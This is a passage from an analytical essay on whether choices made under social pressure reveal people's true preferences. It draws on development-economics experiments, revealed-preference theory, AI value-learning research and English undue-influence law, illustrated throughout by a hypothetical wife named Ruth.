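Two years later, the researchers found no increase in separation or domestic violence among the women most likely to have used the privacy. But these women reported being less happy, less healthy and less at ease than similar women whose husbands had been involved. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that husbands became suspicious when no baby arrived, and treated their wives worse. One woman they interviewed said women on the pill are always worried because pills are not easy to hide in a small house.

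The voucher let a woman make one decision that her husband could not veto, as long as she kept it secret from him, but it did not free her from pressure in general. She might sincerely want the injection and still prefer a marriage in which she could discuss it. The experiment gives good evidence that women wanted the injection, but it did not offer any of them that kind of marriage.

### Finding out what the neighbours think

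Husbands can be under pressure too. In Saudi Arabia, a husband commonly has the final word on whether his wife works. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

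Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view, wrongly think that most others reject it, and act accordingly. Kuran's model would predict this if men kept quiet to protect their reputations. In a separate survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' views much more than those who often did.

The researchers then told half the men how many in their group had agreed. At the end, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The sign-up rate was 23 per cent among men who had not heard the true figure and 9 percentage points higher among those who had. Hearing the figure did not change the law, the jobs on offer or the neighbours' opinions.

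The researchers phoned the men three to five months later. Those who had heard the true figure were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16 per cent versus 6) or interviewed for one (about 6 per cent versus 1). The study was too small to tell whether more wives had found work.

The information could also have changed some men's minds, since hearing that nearly everyone disagrees with you is a reason to think again. The researchers did not ask the men for their opinions again, but the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start, so persuasion can't be the main explanation. Once they thought it was safe, most of these men seem to have acted on a view they already held.

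That was the husbands' view, however, and a wife whose husband signs her up for a job service may be delighted, or may now have to explain to him why she would rather not. A second experiment looked at the choices of about 300 women who had shown interest in doing survey interviews by phone. A Saudi company offered them either a day's work from home or a similar day interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It first told some of them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About 33 per cent of these women chose the mall, compared with 18 per cent of the others, and more of them turned up, according to company records.

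Most of the women still preferred to work at home. Some may have had small children or not wanted to spend a day in a mall, and others may have had husbands among the remaining 18 per cent. Saying that women should be allowed to work is also fairly weak support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found that students in Riyadh also underestimated support for women working, but that the pattern was markedly different for questions about effects on the family. Ruth's relatives might likewise agree that wives should be allowed to work and still think that Ruth's children would suffer for it.

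### Answering without giving oneself away

Bursztyn and colleagues also worried that men might have lied to them. They checked with a list experiment, a method that lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four ordinary statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the extra 0.4 means about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. The interviewer can't tell which three statements someone who answers "three" agrees with, though someone who agrees with all five does reveal her view of the sensitive one.

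In the Saudi national survey, support for women working was 80 per cent by the list method and 82 per cent when the researchers asked directly. The men had apparently been less frank with each other than they were in an anonymous questionnaire.

On other topics, people answer direct and indirect questions differently. De Cao and Lutz (2015) used a list experiment in Ethiopia, described in *Measuring attitudes regarding female genital mutilation through a list experiment*. Their later article, *Sensitive survey questions*, reports that direct questions understated support for cutting by about 10 percentage points. The gap seemed larger among women targeted by a charity's programme, but this difference was not statistically significant and the charity had not chosen the women at random. Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,620 Ethiopian adults for *Indirect questioning method reveals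 hidden support for female genital cutting* and also found support that people did not admit to when asked directly.

These women hid their support for cutting even though their neighbours often share it, presumably because the interviewer reminded them of the officials and charities who condemn it. People can be under pressure from both sides, and may adjust their answers to whichever side is asking. A city social worker who visits Ruth and hears that she longs for a career should consider that Ruth may be doing the same.

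The lists have problems of their own. *Can you repeat the question?* points out that respondents have to search their memories and keep count at the same time, and says the evidence that lists produce more accurate answers is mixed. In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists that suggested fewer Russians supported Vladimir Putin than said so when asked directly, but the researchers cautioned that the method itself might be lowering the estimates.

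This could happen if people undercount on longer lists. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents support a leader and the short list averages 2.0. The long list should average 2.6, but if one respondent in ten overlooks an item, it averages 2.5. The researcher then concludes that support is 50 per cent and that a sixth of the leader's supporters were pretending. In Ethiopia, the same error would have made support for cutting look smaller than it was, so it can't explain why the lists showed more support.

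Careless answers might inflate the list estimates. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 when the sensitive item is added, which looks as if 50 per cent of them said yes to it. *Nothing but the truth* (Lépine et al., 2020) reports that 5.4 per cent of respondents in Burkina Faso disclosed physical violence by a partner when asked directly, while the list estimate was 23.8 per cent. If 40 per cent of respondents had answered the lists at random, the estimate would have been about 23 per cent even if every direct answer had been true. It is hard to believe that so many people answered at random, and fear and shame are obvious reasons to hide violence, but a smaller number of careless answers could still account for part of the gap.

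Even a perfect list experiment would only show what people think now. If C has sincerely stopped wanting a job, she will leave it out of her count, just as B does. The method also measures only groups, so Ruth's friend could use it to learn how many wives in the town secretly want to work, but not whether Ruth is one of them.

### Paying for everyone to leave

The experiments so far removed pressure that came from particular people or from beliefs about them, but pressure can also come from everybody else doing something. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give up theirs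 as well. Students had a reason to answer honestly because a randomly drawn offer would decide whether a deal went through and at what price.

| Four weeks without the platform | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and everyone else stays | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| The user leaves after the other participants have been offered money to leave | needs $39 | needs $37 |
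| All participants leave, including the user | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first row compares being on TikTok with being the one person who is not, while the last row compares it with nobody having TikTok. An observer who saw only the first row would conclude that students value TikTok highly. Let u(1, X) be how well off a student is on the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) how well off she is without it. The first row measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the last row measures u(1, X) − u(0, 0). If we set u(0, 0) at zero, the averages imply that being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24, and being off it while everyone else is on is worth −$79, so she stays.

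Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Their figures illustrate Enoch's point that choosing one option over another does not mean consenting to the set of options. The students chose to use TikTok, but 60 per cent of its users would have paid something to be rid of it together. For Instagram the figure was 46 per cent, so a small majority of its users were not trapped in this sense.

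*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that 83 per cent of the students who did not use TikTok would also pay for everyone to leave. Among users who wished the platforms did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 40 per cent of the TikTok users and 76 per cent of the Instagram users gave as their main motive. To check whether the students just disliked technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. On average, people wanted to be paid for everyone to stop using those.

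The figures are less reliable than they look, because the offer to remove everyone depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at only about 45 per cent. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. Also, 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for a four-week campus-wide break, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok, perhaps because a temporary break is more attractive than losing the app for good.

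The same trap could exist in Ruth's town. Each wife might stay at home because the others do, and because a wife who works has nobody to talk to in the afternoons. Each would then turn down the clinic's offer, even though they might all vote for a town in which most wives had jobs.

### Hidden, adapted or new?

These experiments all gave people a way to act on what they wanted at the time. They could write an answer down, tick a box, use a voucher in secret or learn that fewer people would object. If someone changes her choice soon afterwards, the most natural explanation is that the new choice fits a preference she already had, since getting a voucher in private doesn't usually make someone want contraception.

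An adapted preference would take longer to show up. C would need more than her relatives' permission, perhaps a few years in a town where wives work, and even then her old wish might not return. Researchers therefore have to change people's conditions for longer and ask about their wishes more than once.

Erica Field and colleagues came closer to this in *On Her Own Account* (2021). They worked with rural Indian women who could take paid jobs in a public works programme, which often paid a wife's wages into her husband's account. Some women got only a bank account of their own. Others also got training in using it and had their programme wages paid into it directly. The second group worked more than the first, including in private jobs, where the programme did not affect their pay. Three years later, they also had more liberal views about women working and thought their communities did too.

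For some women, this may have been adapted preferences wearing off. Others may have always thought that wives should work and only become readier to say so. Still others may never have thought about it until they had money of their own and found that they liked it. They would be like Holt, who came to value parenthood through raising a child. Their new view may well be their own, but it isn't an earlier view that they have recovered.

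Suppose 100 wives in a town turn down jobs, and then their relatives stop objecting. Within a month, 20 go out to work. These wives were probably hiding a preference or giving way to pressure. Over the next three years, another 20 come to want jobs. Now suppose somebody had surveyed all 100 at the age of eighteen, and 75 per cent of the late changers (15 of 20) had wanted a career then, compared with 50 per cent of those who never changed (30 of 60). That difference is some evidence that an old preference has come back.

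It is not very strong evidence. A woman who wanted a job at eighteen to get away from her parents may want one at forty-five for the companionship, and those don't seem to be the same preference. The new conditions also bring new pressure. Once 40 of the 100 wives are working, those at home may start to hear remarks about how they spend their days, and some of the late changers may be giving in to those remarks. The students in Franzen and Mader's study moved towards whichever side the group took, and nothing suggests that people yield only to old-fashioned opinions.

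The 60 who never changed are no easier to classify. Pressure can change what people sincerely think, and the change can last after the pressure ends. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi cite an experiment in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously disagreed with them. In their own study of 58 people, 38 per cent of those who discussed a local issue face to face changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information against it. Both experiments recorded what people thought before the pressure began, but there is no such record for anyone who grew up with it. Testing the effect of such an upbringing experimentally would mean choosing at random which girls are taught that wives belong at home, which would be unethical.

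Ruth's friend can't run an experiment with one person either, but she could arrange something like a trial. If the clinic lets Ruth work at the front desk for a month while her mother-in-law is away, and Ruth loves it, her friend will know that Ruth likes the job, but not whether Ruth wanted it when she turned it down.

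## Can true preferences be inferred from choices?

Economists have a way to infer what Ruth wanted without a trial month. She could have taken the job but stayed at home, so they conclude that she preferred to stay at home. A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from a person's choices in this way. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists base their theory of consumers on choices instead of guesses about people's feelings. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the older theories, choices follow from preferences. Samuelson's approach starts from the choices and treats a "preference" as only a formal description of them.

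If "prefers" only means "picked", nobody can be wrong about what Ruth prefers, but her friend learns nothing from being told what she prefers. Economists usually also claim that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and a description of what people picked can't support that claim on its own.

### The last apple

The theory requires only that people choose consistently. Someone who picks x when she could have had y should not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x. In 1993 Amartya Sen showed how easily a polite guest breaks this rule. When the fruit bowl reaches her with one apple left, she would like it but takes nothing, because she doesn't want to be the person who took the last one. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one.

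The rule implies that she prefers nothing to an apple when she makes her first choice, and an apple to nothing when she makes her second. But she isn't confused, because the second apple changed what it means to take the first. The clinic's offer could work the same way. If the clinic hires only one wife, she becomes the wife who works, but if it hires six, Ruth might accept the same job at the same wage.

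*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) points out that it can also matter who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host puts her in the most comfortable chair, but she would not rush to take it herself. Similarly, Ruth might be glad to have the job if her husband lost his and the family needed an income, since her relatives could hardly blame her then.

Norms can hide what people want even when the options stay the same. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) discusses the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If a code of honour keeps them quiet, an observer would infer that they care about each other's sentences, though neither may. Sen concluded that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of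 learning what people want by talking to them and underrated the difficulty of inferring it from their behaviour.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen retells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is furious when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he should have no complaint, since he got the apple he would have chosen. Sen thinks that whether the first boy has lost anything depends on why he would have taken the small apple. If he would have enjoyed his friend's pleasure, he has lost nothing, but if he would only have been doing what he thought was right, he has lost a large apple. Similarly, a wife who stays at home for her mother-in-law's sake may enjoy pleasing her, or may feel that she owes it to her and mind every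 day. Her choice is the same in both cases, so the choice alone does not show which is true.

Bossert and Suzumura (2007) reply that the theory can accommodate norms if the observer takes them into account. An observer who knows that guests may not take the last apple can exclude it from the options, and the guest's choices are then consistent, because she takes an apple whenever the rule allows it. This works well at dinner, where everybody knows the rule, but the observer has to learn the norm from something other than the choices, and still doesn't know whether the guest agrees with it. If Ruth's friend excludes the job from Ruth's options because the town disapproves of it, Ruth's refusal is no evidence of whether she wanted it.

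### Choices that hold in every setting

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) still use choices to judge what is good for people, but accept that choices sometimes conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant. Examples are the order of a list, or which option a person gets by doing nothing. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

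Suppose that Ruth could stay at home, work two afternoons a week or work full time, and that how she ranks these options depends on whether her mother-in-law is in the room.

| Where Ruth decides | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her mother-in-law in the room | home | two afternoons | full time |
| Alone | two afternoons | full time | home |

Ruth ranks two afternoons above full time in both settings, so an employer who insisted on full time would make her worse off. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such comparisons never form a cycle, which makes them usable for policy even when a person's choices look chaotic. But whether Ruth ranks home above two afternoons depends on the setting, so the method can't answer her friend's question.

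Under this method, the evaluator also can't overrule a choice made in a setting she accepts as a guide. If Ruth picks home in any such setting, no other option on the list can count as an unambiguous improvement. Bernheim and Rangel let the evaluator exclude some settings, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, as long as she gives a reason. If the friend excludes the choice Ruth made in front of her mother-in-law, the answer is two afternoons. The mother-in-law would probably exclude the choice Ruth made alone instead, perhaps arguing that Ruth was forgetting her family.

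People can also disagree about which features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the decision instead. A red car is just as red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the car. If Ruth's relatives would be cold to any working wife, however she got the job, their coldness is part of what the job would be like. If they would blame her only for choosing it, they would have no reason to blame her when somebody else decided, so the blame belongs to the conditions of choice, as with the comfortable chair at the garden party. Ruth's relatives may well react in both ways.

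Bernheim and Rangel admit that different people will draw this line in different places, and claim only that their framework shows where people disagree. It does this well for Ruth, whose friend and relatives could agree on every fact about what she would do and still disagree about whether her family's displeasure distorts her choice or is a good reason for it.

### Finding a range

A researcher usually sees each person choose only once, under one kind of pressure. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much researchers can still learn about a whole group. Suppose a job centre offers women an interview, and a coin toss decides whether the clerk presses each woman to accept or decline it. Of those pressed to accept, 60 per cent do so, compared with 30 per cent of those pressed to decline.

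If pressure never backfires, nobody chooses X only when pressed towards Y, or Y only when pressed towards X. The 30 per cent who chose X when the clerk recommended Y would then also have chosen X if the clerk had recommended it, and the 40 per cent who chose Y when the clerk recommended X would have chosen Y in any case. The remaining 30 per cent would choose whichever option the clerk recommended.

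| Group | Pressed towards X | Pressed towards Y | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose X | X | X | 30% |
| Always choose Y | Y | Y | 40% |
| Switch | X | Y | 30% |

If the women who never switch are choosing as they prefer, at least 30 per cent of all the women prefer X and at least 40 per cent prefer Y. The switchers might prefer either, so the share who prefer X is between 30 per cent (if no switcher does) and 60 per cent (if they all do).

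Of every 100 people, 70 never switch, and 30 of those 70, or 43 per cent, prefer X. This figure can narrow the estimate for the whole group only if the switchers have similar preferences, and people who yield to pressure may want different things from people who don't. Goldin and Reck studied a pension plan that enrolled some employees automatically and left others to sign up themselves. Employees who went along with whichever arrangement they met were more likely to want the pension than those who did not, so a researcher who generalised from the second group would have underestimated support for it.

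The range also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If some women do the opposite of whatever a clerk recommends, all of the 30 per cent who chose X against the pressure might be such women, and the range widens to between 0 and 90 per cent. The coin toss matters too, and comparing wives in Ruth's town with wives in the city could not replace it, because people who want careers tend to move to cities.

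Goldin and Reck also require that the pressure not change which of the two outcomes people prefer. Their example is someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes which one she wants, so it is not just a frame. A clerk's raised eyebrow is over before a woman leaves the building, but a sister-in-law's coldness may last for years and become part of what taking a job is like. The method therefore suits pressure from strangers, such as the fund-raiser on the doorstep, much better than pressure from family.

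### Why adaptation breaks the calculation

According to Goldin and Reck, the assumption that people who never switch are choosing what they prefer fails when people make the same mistake under every kind of pressure the researcher observes. In their example, people who are always too impatient take a small payment now over a larger one later, whichever is the default. The researcher can't tell from the data that they are mistaken.

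Adaptation is just as invisible. Suppose that 15 of the 40 per cent who always choose Y would have wanted an interview if they had not grown up hearing that such jobs were for other people. They still choose Y when the clerk is friendly, because that pressure shaped their preferences years ago. If the researcher wants to know what the women want now, the range may still be correct, since these women do now prefer Y. But if she wants to know what they would have wanted without that upbringing, up to 75 per cent might favour X (the old maximum of 60 plus these 15), which is well above the range.

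The assumption fails even for the present preferences of women like D, who turned the clinic down because her aunts had given her the wrong hours. These women choose Y every time, although the interview would serve what they already care about.

The calculation can also look most precise where the pressure has been most thorough. In a town that had taught nearly every girl to want only a home, perhaps 10 per cent of women would choose X whichever way the clerk pushed. Because nobody would switch, the researcher would report that exactly 10 per cent prefer X. A narrow range shows that the clerk has little effect on the women's choices, but it doesn't rule out the influence of other people.

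### Is there a preference underneath?

Goldin and Reck assume that each switcher has a preference that the pressure conceals. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden attacked this idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the economist's task is to purify people's choices by working out what the inner agent would have chosen without the shell's errors. Infante and colleagues find no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

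They discuss a man in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. There may be no answer to which he prefers regardless of the display, though it seems natural to say that he really prefers one and the display misleads him. Someone with the same tastes, all the relevant information, unlimited attention and complete self-control might still feel more like cake when it is in front of him. He need not be making a mistake in his reasoning, because reasoning doesn't tell anyone how much to want cake.

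The same could be true of some women at the job centre. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that anyone who thinks switchers have no preference that should count can use only the choices of people who never switch. In the example, 30 per cent want an interview, 40 per cent do not, and the rest may have no settled preference that a better method could uncover.

This is a strong objection to looking for hidden preferences behind every inconsistency, but it is weaker in A's case. She knows she would like the job and can say why she turned it down. The women in Lusaka who used a contraceptive voucher without telling their husbands also knew what they wanted. We don't have to imagine an inner rational agent to describe people who know their own wishes and whose relatives are in the way. The objection applies better to a woman who prefers the clinic after having lunch with its receptionist, prefers home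 after having lunch with her mother-in-law, and is equally sincere both times.

### Do shame and pride count?

Purifying choices also means deciding whether to remove social feelings. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues tried to measure these feelings in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022). In one experiment, they asked members of an American YMCA how much they would pay to have their gym attendance revealed to other participants, or to prevent that, for different numbers of visits they might make.

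Publicizing attendance made people exercise more. Those who went often enjoyed the recognition, while those who seldom went would have paid to avoid the publicity. Experiments on effort for charity gave a similar result. Some members came because staying away had become more embarrassing, so higher attendance did not show that the scheme was good for everyone, even though each member chose to come.

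Shame and pride seem to affect how well people's lives go, since people will give up money to feel pride and to avoid shame. An economist who dismissed A's dread of family rows as a distortion, and pushed her to take the job at the clinic, might make her miserable. But her dread does not count in the relatives' favour. In the earlier example, the job was worth 3 to A and the penalty made her worse off by 5. While the relatives keep up the penalty, she is better off at home by 2. If they dropped it, she could take the job and be better off by 3 than she is now. Her shame is therefore a reason for her friend not to push her and for the relatives to stop.

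It is harder to say whether pride is part of what a person values or part of the pressure on her. Ruth may feel proud when her mother-in-law tells the neighbours she is a good mother. Most people want somebody's good opinion, and it would be strange to leave that out of a description of what Ruth wants. But the praise is also one of the ways the town keeps wives at home. The experiment puts a price on such feelings but can't settle which they are.

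### What a machine could learn from watching

Some AI researchers hope that machines can learn what people value by observing them, so that nobody has to write it all down. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program analyses a person's actions and searches for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain her behaviour. The program can then act on her behalf by choosing actions that lead to high scores.

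Most such programs allow for human error by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and that their mistakes are random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is how good option c is expected to be for the person, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose β is 1 and a woman turns down nine job offers out of ten. The program infers that staying at home is worth about 2.2 more to her than a job, because the natural logarithm of nine is 2.2. If she declined only because of her relatives, this inference is wrong, and the program's estimate becomes more certain each time she gives in to them. Unlike random mistakes, which cancel out over many choices, the relatives' pressure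 always favors staying at home.

A program cannot learn both what the woman wants and how she goes wrong just by observing her, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all of her rationality and biases. If her behaviour is π, a planner and a reward function fit it when p(R) = π.

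Even if the program knew exactly what she would do in every situation, her behaviour would not rule out any account of what she wants. Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and simply produces that behaviour. More observation therefore can't help.

The same choices can fit opposite goals. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If Ruth gives home a score of 1 and the job 0 and picks the higher score, she stays at home. She also stays at home if she gives home −1 and the job 0 and picks the lower score. In the first case she gets what she wants, but in the second she systematically acts against her own preferences.

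### Why simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. Turning such a pair into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the opposite is almost exactly as simple.

Some absurd accounts of Ruth's choices are about as simple as any account that fits can be. In one, she wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she wants exactly what she does at each moment and is never mistaken. In a third, she hates whatever she does and always does what she hates most. A believable account, in which she likes the idea of a job, adores her children and gives in too easily when people are cross, needs much more detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove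 it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could contrive one in which the believable account was very short. The point about opposite goals is harder to escape, because almost any ordinary language can easily reverse a goal with a minus sign.

Nobody seriously thinks that Ruth is trying to ruin her life. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. A machine that learned about people would need such assumptions too, and its builders would have to supply them.

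Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss social pressure, but their result applies directly to it. Under social pressure, rival accounts of A's preferences are no longer absurd, and at least two accounts fit everything A would do.

| What A wants | How A decides | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| the job (3) and her relatives' goodwill (5) | picks the best option | help her keep their goodwill |
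| the job (3) | gives in whenever relatives disapprove | help her stand up to them |

If an experimenter lifted the penalty, A would take the job, as both accounts predict. The experiment can therefore show that the penalty stopped her, but not whether yielding to it was a sensible way to keep something she valued or a weakness she would be better off without. Bernheim and Rangel's evaluator has the same difficulty in deciding whether the family's coldness is part of the option or part of the conditions under which she chooses.

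Asking A would help her friend a lot, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it could settle the matter for a machine, because people's reports of their own values change with something as trivial as question order. They also cite Joan Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Builders who grew up in large, close families might find the first account of A obvious, while those who left home at eighteen might favour the second, and their machines would then give A different advice.

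### Are preferences the right target?

If choices can't reveal what people value without outside assumptions, perhaps AI systems should aim at something else. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several targets, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests. Gabriel gives three reasons against relying on revealed preferences: people sometimes want what harms them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and their preferences adapt to deprivation, as Sen argued. A system that responded only to preferences could therefore act on data that reflects long-standing discrimination.

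Suppose a job website in Ruth's town stops showing vacancies to married women because they rarely click on them. Nobody at the company disapproves of working wives, but the next generation of wives sees no vacancies and clicks on even fewer. Gabriel's second problem also arises if a household assistant serves the whole family. Ruth's mother-in-law wants Ruth to stay at home, and unless the assistant has instructions to discount wishes about other people's lives, it will weigh her wish along with Ruth's.

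Gabriel considers aiming instead at informed and rational preferences, which would help D, or at people's interests, which would help the woman who goes hungry for her husband. Neither target would pick out C. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. Such principles could stop the mother-in-law's wishes from counting against Ruth, but they help less with adaptation. Gabriel mentions adaptation as a reason to distrust preferences but does not discuss it as a problem for endorsement. People who have learned to expect unfair treatment may also endorse unfair principles.

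According to one argument that circulates among alignment researchers, the main problem is preference falsification, starting with the people who build the systems. If a laboratory has all its staff work towards a goal that a committee wrote, staff who suppress their own wishes to pursue it are serving the committee, unless the committee has captured what humans value. On this view, building a machine that helps people get what they want requires someone on the project to be in touch with their own wants, and people who have spent years saying what pleases their superiors have lost touch with theirs.

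The worry is sensible, because an engineer who is afraid to say that a product makes its users unhappy will not help anyone fix it. But the argument needs deep falsification to be very common, and the evidence for that is thin. Its supporters point to people who say they don't mind which restaurant they go to, but some people really don't mind. They also point to adults whose stated values differ from children's, but adults have had longer to think. Someone who hides her own wishes at work may still be able to study other people's competently. The argument presents social pressure as a serious problem, but mostly for researchers, and it gives a machine no way to find out whether Ruth is hiding anything.

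### Norms, reasons and changing preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI alignment to give up preferences as its main target. They object that the usual approach treats a person's preferences as complete, unchanging and independent of context and other people. They would rather align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

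This could help Ruth without anyone needing to discover her true preference. A good careers adviser tells a client about suitable vacancies whether or not she is married, and does not tell her mother-in-law about the conversation. An AI adviser that met those standards would leave A free to apply in private and B free to ignore the suggestions. But people have to agree on the standards first. In Ruth's town, they might agree that a good household assistant should remind wives of their duties, and the wives who objected might keep quiet at the meeting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption that preferences are asocial, but their proposal protects people from social pressure only if the negotiation is free of it.

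Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, discuss social pressure more directly. They argue that preference rankings mix people's values with addictions, fads and pressure from others. In their example, a ranking that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or being pushed by others. Economists have tried to correct preferences by leaving out distorted choices or imagining better-informed choosers. Edelman and colleagues reply that nobody can decide what counts as distorted or fully informed without bringing in values from outside the ranking. Their argument differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's but supports the same conclusion.

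One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would record why people value things and how their values fit together. A ranking can show that a woman puts her family above a job at a clinic. A thick model might also record that she wants to be home when her children return from school and doesn't object to working in the mornings. An assistant that knew this could suggest the early shift. If the only reason she could give for refusing the job was that people would talk, the assistant would have reason to treat her refusal as a response to pressure.

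Edelman and colleagues also want such models to distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Hill's deferential wife is as hard a case for these models as for the procedural accounts, because she would endorse her deference on reflection. Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It does at least collect the right kind of information, since A and B would probably give different reasons for the same refusal if A felt safe enough to be honest.

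Using a machine to ask people about their reasons may also change those reasons. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences by interacting with others, with tools and with whoever is questioning them. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and deepest values, with every layer open to change. They cite research in which choosing an option led people to value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

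This makes it harder to learn Ruth's preferences by watching her for longer. Suppose she was undecided about the clinic, turned it down to avoid a row, and then came to like staying at home partly because she had chosen it. Her next ten refusals would look like further evidence of a preference that the first refusal helped to create.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want limits on manipulation, and they want people's values to develop in ways that remain coherent, rest on good information and have those people's endorsement on reflection. This is a useful standard for a company whose assistant talks to Ruth every day. It would count against a shopping assistant that made her anxious about her kitchen to get her to buy more for it.

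But they mainly want to govern the machine's influence. They mention feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience, but they don't develop a method for telling which of those preferences are a person's own. An assistant could keep its own influence on Ruth very small and leave her relatives' influence unchanged. Or it could try to counteract theirs, perhaps by mentioning the clinic every Monday and introducing her to wives who work. Her friend might call that restoring a balance, but her mother-in-law would call it interference, and Ruth herself might want to switch the assistant off.

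## How do courts and doctors decide whether a pressured choice counts?

A surgeon may have only an hour to decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of blood, and a judge has to rule on whether a wife's signature lets the bank take her house. English judges usually ask separately whether the person was able to decide and whether the decision was really theirs.

Courts and doctors first ask whether the person has the mental capacity to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The second question is whether she chose voluntarily, since a woman may fully understand a document and sign it because her husband has frightened her. Ruth clearly has capacity, so a judge who doubted her refusal of the job would have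 to ask what her relatives did.

### Wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts

Suppose a man's business needs an overdraft and the bank wants the family home as security. His wife owns half the home, so she has to sign too. The business fails, the bank tries to take the house, and she says she signed only because of her husband. Seven wives made this argument in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a group of eight appeals to the House of Lords, then the highest court. The eighth wife was suing her solicitor.

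The wives argued that their husbands had used undue influence, meaning that they had misused their influence to get the wives' consent. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, said the idea could not be defined more precisely, but he described two forms. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of a person who trusts or depends on you, which may not require a threat. In a nineteenth-century example, a father who had run out of money persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their inheritance for his mortgage debts.

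A person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But a court will normally infer it if she shows that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other person then has to produce evidence against the inference. The second condition keeps courts from having to be suspicious of ordinary gifts. A daughter's gift of her flat to her father calls for an explanation, but a jumper for his birthday does not.

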